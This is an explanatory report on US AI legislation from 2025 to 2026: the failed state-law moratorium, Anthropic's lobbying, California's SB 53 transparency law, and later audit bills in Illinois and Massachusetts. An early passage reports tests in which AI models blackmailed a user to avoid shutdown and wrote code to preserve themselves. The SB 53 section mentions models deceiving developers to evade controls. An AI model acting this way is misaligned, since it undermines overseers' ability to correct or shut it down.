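Dario Amodei attacked that assumption in a guest essay for the New York Times, published the day the Senate committee released its text. He wrote that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for a ten-year freeze. He thought AI systems could fundamentally change the world within two years, and "in 10 years, all bets are off", as Fortune (2025) quoted him. A freeze until 2035 would therefore bind the states past the point where anyone could foresee what they might need to do.

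Amodei next argued that AI models were already behaving dangerously in tests. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he described an internal experiment in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the user cancelled a plan to shut it down. He said that in other tests, OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to preserve itself and Google's Gemini was close to being able to help with cyberattacks. He compared such tests to the wind-tunnel tests engineers use to look for defects in an aircraft before anyone flies in it.

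His third premise was that the public learned about these results only because companies chose to publish them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks and gave outside researchers some access to their models, but no federal law required either, so a company could stop at any time.

Amodei concluded from these premises that the moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that without a federal plan it would produce "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy as a backstop. LeadingAge Ohio's *Anthropic CEO Says Proposed 10-year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) repeated both remarks from a Reuters summary.

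He proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish how they test the models, reduce their risks, and decide whether to release them. Until Congress passed such a standard, states could adopt narrow disclosure rules designed to defer to it later. Once in place, the federal standard could preempt state measures.

Amodei therefore agreed with the associations that the country should end up with one set of rules, but they disagreed about the order of events and about who should bear the risk that Congress would do nothing. A decade of inaction in Congress would leave AI largely unregulated under the moratorium, whereas under Amodei's plan it would leave companies with the patchwork of state laws they complained about.

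Congress could still have passed a federal law, or repealed the moratorium, in any of those ten years, but the moratorium would have made a federal law less likely. Companies accept national rules partly to escape state ones, and with state laws paused they would have had much less reason to bargain.

If AI changes so quickly that a ten-year freeze is reckless, a detailed statute may also be out of date soon after it passes. Looking back in June 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had settled on transparency because laws written too early risked imposing pointless paperwork while missing the most serious dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence for more precise laws later. This reasoning supports transparency laws, but not the hundreds of other state bills on hiring, insurance or political advertising, which the essay did not defend and which would survive if the moratorium failed. Anthropic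 evidently preferred to put up with those bills rather than lose the chance of a state transparency law.

Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* treated Anthropic's argument as an established company's attempt to hold back its rivals.

### Anthropic's lobbying

The essay was the public part of a campaign that reportedly also included private lobbying. On 30 May, Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported for the news site Semafor that Anthropic had been lobbying members of Congress to vote against preemption of state AI laws. He cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Anthropic declined to comment. The report does not identify the members or make clear whether the company wanted them to vote against the whole budget bill or only the AI provision. Opposing only the provision would have been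 a far smaller request to make of a Republican.

The lobbying had annoyed White House staff, according to one of Albergotti's sources. He doubted it would achieve much, because the provision already faced serious obstacles in Congress and the courts. He thought Anthropic might gain more in the long run by looking principled to the researchers it wanted to hire.

### How the moratorium failed

Republicans could lose only three of their senators on the budget bill if every Democrat opposed it. An amendment to remove the moratorium needed four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. Bloomberg Government reported that four Republicans had publicly expressed doubts about the moratorium by 25 June. Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri had promised to remove it. Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to be free to innovate, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought ten years "might be a little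 long."

Blackburn's deal with Cruz could have saved the provision, but it lasted less than a day. A coalition of more than 130 organisations, many concerned with children's safety, warned that states would now have to prove that their child protection laws did not burden AI too heavily. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quoted the coalition at length. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal. She told Axios (2025) that the text could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass federal protections before blocking state laws. She said more bluntly on the Senate floor that "this body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", as reported by Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

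Blackburn offered the amendment to remove the moratorium with Cantwell. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted no. The Senate passed the budget bill later that day without the moratorium.

The moratorium had a better chance of surviving than the final margin suggests, because the outcome depended on about four Republicans. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the amendment to remove the moratorium had enough votes to pass, and senators gained nothing by voting against it. Even Cruz voted for removal, though he is very unlikely to have changed his mind about the moratorium's merits overnight.

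Those Republicans were under pressure from their own party at home. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes letters from 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers. The lawmakers came from all 50 states and both parties, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, objected that the provision overrode state laws without replacing them with federal safeguards. Child-safety groups such as Fairplay and Common Sense Media also wrote to the Senate in a letter led by Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice.

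### How much credit Anthropic deserves

Amodei's essay probably had little effect on the opposition to the moratorium. The attorneys general had written in May, before the essay appeared, and Blackburn had opposed the provision from the start of the Senate debate, citing musicians and children. Axios (2025) reported that other Republicans wanted to keep AI laws their states already had, or worried about their broadband grants. None of these objections depended on what a frontier model might do in ten years, and a federal transparency rule for a few large developers would not have resolved them.

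Three accounts of the defeat do not name Anthropic as a cause. The law firm Mintz credited state attorneys general, civil rights advocates and some Republican senators in *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Andrews described a long list of opponents without mentioning Anthropic. Cruz, who was looking for someone to blame, named China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and various left-wing groups, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, though an AI company that had lobbied against him would have been an obvious addition.

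Amodei's best argument was that the moratorium would leave a regulatory vacuum, but Heritage and many others were making it too. He added his standing as the head of a leading AI developer. The trade associations claimed to speak for American AI companies, while he was saying in a national newspaper that the industry could accept state transparency laws. That may have made it easier for a business-friendly senator to vote against the moratorium. Anthropic's lobbyists may also have changed someone's mind in private. Because the Senate deleted the provision, there is no amended text to compare with the company's requests, as there was with SB 1047.

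Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium influenced the company's later choices more than it influenced the vote. If the House version had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, the transparency bill Anthropic endorsed in September 2025.

### The defence bill and Executive Order 14365

Within months, supporters of the pause tried again. In November 2025 they sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, another measure that Congress has to pass, according to the Center for American Progress. Trump complained publicly about 50 different state regimes for AI. NetChoice repeated his complaint and urged Congress to impose a temporary pause at once so that it could write a national framework. Amodei had objected in June to pausing state laws before a national framework was in place. Congress passed the defence bill without the pause.

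Trump then acted on his own, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from BEAD's non-deployment funds, the broadband money not spent on building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), California Democrats opposed a draft of the order that had circulated in November, which they understood would also urge federal regulators to treat some state safeguards as preempted.

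The order was weaker than the moratorium because a president cannot repeal state laws. Each one stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) recognised this limit when it praised Trump for the order and, in the same statement, called on Congress to make a national policy permanent.

### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", whereas the 2025 proposal had offered no standard. CCIA's response was favourable but guarded. Schruers said the framework showed the urgency of advancing American leadership in AI, but he warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge." CCIA's chief economist had estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would benefit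 the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI, so the total depends almost entirely on his forecast of how much state laws slow adoption.

It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic responded publicly to the executive order or the framework. Its 2025 argument does not settle whether it should have supported the framework, because Amodei had accepted preemption as part of a federal transparency standard. A "minimally burdensome" standard could require developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results, which could satisfy Amodei, or it could require almost nothing, in which case preemption would recreate the vacuum he had warned about.

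Despite the threat of federal lawsuits, Anthropic kept supporting state legislation after the order rather than waiting for Congress. It backed SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. States also kept legislating. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it would fragment regulation, but he signed it. By July, the House had a bipartisan bill on frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act, with its own preemption clause.

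## SB 53: Anthropic's endorsement of a California transparency law

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, his successor to SB 1047, on 7 January 2025, and the state Senate passed it on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Congress was then considering the moratorium on state AI laws. At that stage the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and no senator voted against it. In July Wiener added the transparency rules that became its core, as Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, announced. He drew on the report of an expert group that Newsom had set up.

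### The governor's working group

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of UC Berkeley's computing college. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

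The group argued partly from the history of other industries, such as tobacco, whose companies hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. AI developers also know more than outsiders about the risks of their models, so the group wanted them to disclose their risk assessments and report serious incidents. It also suggested protecting employees who report dangerous but legal conduct, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy. It called outside risk assessment essential in a passage quoted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July.

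The group was cautious about how to choose which developers to regulate. It thought computing power might serve as a simple first filter, but it advised against thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. Supporters and opponents of SB 53 could therefore both quote the report. The final law follows the group's advice on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblowers, but it has a revenue threshold and does not require outside assessment.

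### What the law requires

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The provisions below come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September.

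A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the law. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

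A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A smaller frontier developer must publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

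SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

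All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, only if the theft leads to injury, death or a catastrophe. But they must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody gets hurt, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

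The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

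The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or that violates its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but this penalty does not apply to them.

SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law that is at least as strict, which developers can then follow instead. This provision brings SB 53 close to the kind of state law that Dario Amodei had proposed in June.

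### How it differs from SB 1047

SB 53 drops SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and leaves release decisions to the developer. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. It also does not require audits, customer checks for computing clusters, or a way for developers to shut a model down.

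The penalties are also smaller. The $1 million cap is about a tenth of the lowest cap for a first violation under SB 1047, and 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to it.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer just for failing to publish its safety framework, whereas the main remedy for that failure under SB 1047 was an injunction.

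SB 53 is also closer to what Anthropic had requested in July 2024. It makes three changes that the legislature had refused to make in SB 1047: it drops the customer checks, allows 15 days for incident reports, and replaces the open-ended definition of critical harm with a closed one that excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It only partly meets the fourth refused request, for narrower whistleblower protection. The protection covers fewer people than in SB 1047, but they can still report dangers that involve no breach.

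SB 53 omits the liability for poor safety protocols that was central to Anthropic's 2024 letter. The Attorney General can penalise a company for breaking its promises, but a company can reduce that risk by promising less. Anthropic still gave SB 53 the clear endorsement it had withheld from SB 1047. Either it cared more about avoiding prescriptive rules than about liability, or it had concluded after the veto that a liability bill could not become law.

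### What the associations asked for

In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed nine organisations against the bill. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association, the Business Software Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation opposed it outright. The committee listed CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, as "oppose unless amended". It cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after amendments on 5 September. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet evidently had time, because they wrote jointly about the amended text.

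All three had signed the letter declaring that SB 1047 could not be fixed. In July 2025, a CalChamber coalition wrote that it could not yet support SB 53 but expected amendments could resolve its concerns. The table compares the main requests in the July letter and the September joint letter with SB 53's final text.

| Request | Result | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate according to a model's risk, not the developer's size | Refused | Revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million |
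| End the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers | Met | Department of Technology advises the legislature instead |
| Unify and narrow the definitions of risk | In part | One main definition, with new exceptions; theft, extortion and cyberattacks remain |
| Require less detail in safety frameworks | Met | Simpler contents |
| Let existing model cards replace the transparency report | Met | A model card with the required information is enough |
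| Punish false statements only if intentional or reckless | In part | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Allow more time to investigate incidents | In part | 15 days remain, but developers can amend a report later |
| Exclude models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified | Refused | No general exclusion |
| Allow redaction of any confidential information | Refused | Same grounds as before, such as trade secrets and security |
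| Take contractors out of the definition of "employee" | Met | Contractors have no protection under the new rules |
| Leave whistleblowing to existing law | Refused | Separate rules for frontier developers remain |
| Give companies 60 days to correct a violation | Refused | No correction period |
| Enforce only against material failures | Refused | Minor violations count, though severity affects the penalty |

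The legislature met four of these thirteen requests, partly met three and refused six. The committee wrote that the bill had narrowed "to address opposition concerns", which is better evidence of the associations' influence than a match between requests and results. But the committee did not attribute individual changes to particular groups.

In July, the coalition objected to calling contractors employees, but it suggested a new term, "covered person", that would have included both. The legislature went further than the coalition had asked and removed contractors altogether. The committee pointed out that this left outside auditors and red-teamers, who test models by attacking them, without protection.

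The coalition's main complaint, about company size, conflicted with most of its other requests. It argued that the bill ignored dangerous models from small developers, and the working group's report supported that argument. Taken literally, the request would have extended the law to more companies. The September letter also described the bill as covering only models whose developers had at least $500 million in revenue, and did not mention the lighter duties that now applied to smaller frontier developers.

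### The concessions of 5 September

The table omits some of the largest concessions. In July, after CalChamber's coalition wrote its letter, the committee added yearly outside audits starting in 2030. The auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its safety framework and identified any parts of the framework too vague to check. The September amendments deleted the audits, although the working group had stressed outside assessment. Deleting the audits may have been the most important change, because a company that writes its own framework has a reason to keep its promises vague. The amendments also barred local governments from regulating frontier models and moved risk assessments of internal use from public documents to the confidential summaries.

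The reduction in the maximum penalty, from $10 million to $1 million, is easier to misread. The July amendments had set out four caps, as the committee's July analysis shows:

- $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no serious risk, with 30 days to correct a first one
- $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both
- $1 million for a first violation that was both
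- $10 million for any later violation that was both

The September text replaced all of these with a single cap of $1 million. The maximum fell from $10 million for a company that repeatedly and knowingly created serious danger. But it rose from $10,000 for a company that published a document late by mistake, and the 30 days to correct the mistake disappeared. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet complained that SB 53 now imposed a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". That figure was the maximum, and a court would presumably order far less for a harmless mistake.

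### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the amendments. It had not been on the committee's list of supporters in July. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53. If Anthropic was still a member of TechNet, it was again dissenting from its trade group.

Anthropic repeated that it preferred a federal law but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure and for sparing smaller companies that were less likely to build powerful models. It also said the law would formalise practices that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed.

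Anthropic argued that a legal duty mattered even if the leading developers already did most of what SB 53 required voluntarily, because competition could tempt them to cut back on safety work and disclosure as their models became more powerful. The law would stop a company from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. The argument is reasonable, but it also means that the endorsement committed Anthropic to little it wasn't already doing.

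Amodei told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, because a law that required precise tests would soon be out of date. The final version of that bill let developers write their own protocols, so his criticism better fits its early drafts or the binding audit rules he had objected to at the time. He thought SB 53 could go further.

Anthropic named three areas for improvement. It called the computing threshold "an acceptable starting point" but said it might miss some powerful models. It also said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safety measures, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

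The last two proposals conflicted with amendments made three days earlier, which had simplified the disclosures and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope. Anthropic therefore accepted a weaker bill than it said it wanted. It did not ask for the audits to be restored and, unlike in July 2024, attached no conditions to its support. In its letter to the legislature, as quoted in the committee's September analysis, Anthropic said only that no major bill is perfect and did not mention the three proposals.

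### Whether the endorsement helped

The endorsement came too late to change the text, which was last amended on 5 September, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. It could still have affected the votes or Newsom's decision.

It is not clear that the bill needed Anthropic's endorsement to pass. Two Assembly committees had already approved it 12–0 and 10–0. The full Assembly passed it on 12 September, apparently with 59 votes, compared with 48 for SB 1047. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Nine senators had voted against SB 1047 at the same stage, so neither the concessions nor the endorsement seems to have reduced Senate opposition by much. The legislature had also passed SB 1047, a tougher bill, with only qualified approval from Anthropic.

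Newsom's signature was less certain, and KQED reported on the day of the endorsement that Anthropic's support might help convince him. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed. This time a large California developer supported the bill without reservation, which made it harder to argue that the law would damage the state's AI industry. That could have been useful to Newsom, who had cited the number of AI companies in California in his veto message.

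But Newsom had other reasons to sign. Much of the bill matched the main recommendations of his own expert working group. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a statement in which Wiener later thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", so the governor or his staff evidently helped shape the bill before it reached him.

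Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and added one for revenue, so that criticism applied at least as strongly to the new bill, yet he signed it. The bills differed most in the burden they placed on developers. SB 53 mainly required disclosure and left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and larger penalties. This suggests that the lighter duties mattered more to him than the scope.

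The evidence therefore better supports the view that Anthropic endorsed the bill after the decisive changes had been made. It is less clear that the concessions of 5 September were decisive. The July version already relied on disclosure and lacked SB 1047's duty of care, and Newsom might have signed it even with the audits and larger penalties.

Anthropic may have had more influence before September. When the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July, it noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its own proposal for a transparency law. After the signing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table", according to KQED. It is unconfirmed which changes, if any, resulted. Other companies or the associations probably prompted the September concessions on detail and flexibility, since Anthropic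 wanted the opposite.

### What Wiener and Newsom said

Wiener welcomed the endorsement. He told KQED that AI companies' positions on safety were often hard to predict, but "Never Anthropic", and he called the company "a courageous and steadfast champion for innovating safely and responsibly." After the bill passed, while awaiting Newsom's decision, Wiener's office published supportive statements from startup founders, academics and advocates, but none from Anthropic. This suggests, though only weakly because it is one press release, that the office did not consider the endorsement its best argument.

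Newsom hinted at his support the week before he signed, according to The Hill. He signed the bill on 29 September, saying that California had shown it could protect its communities while the AI industry continued to thrive, and that the legislation "strikes that balance." *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), addressed to the Senate, states that the law would establish "state-level oversight" of advanced AI and help California respond to critical safety incidents.

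The Silicon Valley Leadership Group responded that it would keep working with the state so that new laws did not place "undue burdens" on innovative companies. Meta called the law a positive step.

### The law since January 2026

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted it would probably be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. It is unconfirmed whether the Attorney General has sought a penalty under it, or how many incidents developers have reported.

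The secrecy rules make the law's first year hard for outsiders to judge. Incident reports, whistleblower reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 1 January 2027. The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports and the Department of Technology's first recommendations on whether to change the thresholds are due the same day. A developer could therefore have reported a critical safety incident early in 2026 without the public learning of it that year.

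Outsiders can already read the safety frameworks and the reports on new models, and compare companies' promises. They are much less likely to learn whether a company keeps its promises. Without the audits, exposing a broken promise depends mainly on employees who come forward and on the Attorney General.

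## State audit and evaluation bills in 2026

California's legislature removed the audits from SB 53 a few days before passing it. Within a year, Illinois had enacted a yearly audit for the largest AI developers, and the Massachusetts Senate had voted to require outside evaluations as well. An audit checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, while an evaluation assesses how dangerous its models are, whatever the framework contains. A vague framework might therefore make an audit easy to pass, but it would not help the developer in an evaluation.

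### The Massachusetts proposal

The Massachusetts rules are part of a large economic development bill that also covers housing, research funding and electric scooters. An early draft required a yearly compliance audit. CCIA and SIIA (2026) urged a joint committee to reject it on 1 July, and six days later they sent the House a nearly identical letter about a similar amendment. The Senate's draft of 16 July was milder and close to what the two associations wanted. According to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, it required safety frameworks but left a commission to consider whether to make audits compulsory.

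The Senate then went much further, passing the bill with an amendment on 23 July. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the printed amendment, created three duties for large frontier developers.

First, a developer would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering the models it had released and any internal model that was materially more capable. The report would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. Second, an outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had complied with the law's other transparency rules.

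The third duty, an outside evaluation at least once every 120 days, was new for a US state. The evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk from the developer's models, examine how far the models could automate AI research, and review the latest risk report, including whether its redactions were justified. The developer would have to provide its most capable models and unredacted documents, and give reasonable answers to relevant questions, but it could insist on secure conditions, such as review on its own premises. The evaluator itself would publish its report within 30 days of delivering it.

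Developers would choose their evaluators and, unless the state arranged other funding, pay them. The amendment prohibits payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to certify their independence to the Attorney General. But an evaluator that hopes to be hired again in four months still has a reason to be lenient. The Attorney General could publish ratings of evaluators, which might reward the stricter ones.

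The dates are a weakness because developers would have to hire the first evaluators before standards for evaluators existed. Audits and evaluations would begin on 1 January 2027, but the Attorney General would have a year after the law took effect to write the standards.

The House and Governor Maura Healey must still agree to the safeguards, which Healey did not include in her original proposal (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, Bloomberg, 2026). On 16 November the economic development bill was still with a conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' versions. The deadline for a final vote is 5 January 2027 (NEPM, *Pre-holiday crunch*, 2026). The audits and evaluations were due to start before then, so negotiators will probably have to change the dates if they keep these requirements.

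### Anthropic's shift from disclosure to outside evaluation

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. OpenAI and Google opposed it. According to Drecksler's *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), OpenAI wrote to the conference committee in August that Massachusetts should copy Illinois, and Google objected that no testing standards existed yet.

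On 21 July, two days before the Senate vote, Anthropic had explained its new position while announcing a donation to an AI policy group. Anthropic (2026) wrote that models were advancing so fast that "transparency alone is insufficient." It cited its own Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. It warned that such a model could threaten hospitals or the energy grid in the wrong hands.

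The company wanted the law to require developers to test models that posed a catastrophic risk, publish their findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. It also wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and, eventually, slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

This was a considerable change from Anthropic's earlier positions. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53 without its audit requirement, and in 2024 Amodei feared that SB 1047's audit rules would let a state agency dictate safety measures.

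The Massachusetts text partly avoids Amodei's earlier objection. The Attorney General would set standards for evaluators, while developers would still decide how to make their models safe. But a critical public report could strongly pressure a developer to change its methods, so Anthropic was accepting more outside influence than it had wanted in 2024.

The Massachusetts proposal is weaker than Anthropic's list in one important respect, because the state could not use an evaluator's findings to halt development. An evaluator could tell the public that a model was dangerous, and the developer could still legally keep it on the market. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has argued of outside testing in general that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools," as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda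 Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois lawmakers announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026 as part of an eight-bill package. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 about a week later, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

Much of the Illinois law resembles California's SB 53, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue. The main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

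The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. Some news reports wrongly described the audits as safety testing of the models. OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the audits to a yearly car inspection, which covers brake lights and windscreen wipers. He told Ryan that the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

Anthropic and OpenAI both testified for the Illinois bill, although WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic claimed to be the first AI lab to support it. TechNet's representative criticised the audits in committee, so if the two companies were still members, they were both dissenting from its position.

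Three other associations, NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the whole bill, according to *Show Your Work* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. NetChoice's written testimony, *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (Fields, 2026), asked the committee to remove the audits if it would not reject the bill.

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* named Anthropic among those whose recommendations and requests led to the May amendments, along with the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI and Senate Republicans. The amendments clarified who could perform an audit and what it should include, added protection for confidential information, and moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028. Which of these changes Anthropic requested is unconfirmed. Some of the changes addressed the associations' concerns, but the audit requirement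 stayed in the bill.

### New York and California

New York's legislature originally included an audit requirement in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights said had "heavy industry influence". The version that became law in December 2025 relies on disclosure. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

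In November 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state-run AI testing programme at Binghamton University that will involve more than 80 scientists. The programme can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. An evaluator in Massachusetts, by contrast, would have a right to examine a developer's most capable models.

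Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who would audit or certify AI systems. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally proposed state-approved private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. These proposals could ease the shortage of recognised auditors, but neither bill, in its 2025 form, would have required a frontier developer to hire one. The bills' later history is unconfirmed.

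California officials still wanted mandatory audits in October 2026, though lawmakers were still learning about the evaluator's job, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

| Bill | Outside check | What associations asked for | What Anthropic asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts economic development bill | Yearly audit, plus an evaluation at least every 120 days | CCIA and SIIA, on earlier drafts: study feasibility before requiring audits. Massachusetts High Technology Council: omit or substantially revise the Senate's rules | Supported the Senate proposal; any requested changes unconfirmed |
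| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | NetChoice: reject the bill or remove the audits. Chamber of Progress: reject the bill. CCIA: opposed. TechNet: objected to audits without national standards | Supported the bill and requested amendments |
| New York RAISE Act | None in the final law | Requests by individual associations unconfirmed | Position on the audit requirement unconfirmed |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary certification by private bodies (2025 text) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
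| California AB 1405 | State register of AI auditors (2025 text) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Anthropic was most isolated from the other leading developers in Massachusetts. Even there, the developers disagreed more about who should require outside evaluation than about the principle of it. OpenAI, for example, supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

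### Whether qualified auditors exist

The associations' main objection was that AI safety auditing is too immature to be compulsory. In their House letter, CCIA and SIIA (2026) wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" for such audits. They added that auditors had no widely recognised certification, licence or oversight. They wanted Massachusetts to follow Virginia, which had ordered a study of whether independent bodies could verify AI systems and whether objective measures of risk existed.

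Critics in Illinois made similar points. State Senator John Curran said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. TechNet's Ninia Linero objected that private companies would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, warned that developers would have to open sensitive systems to "untested auditors", according to SoylentNews.

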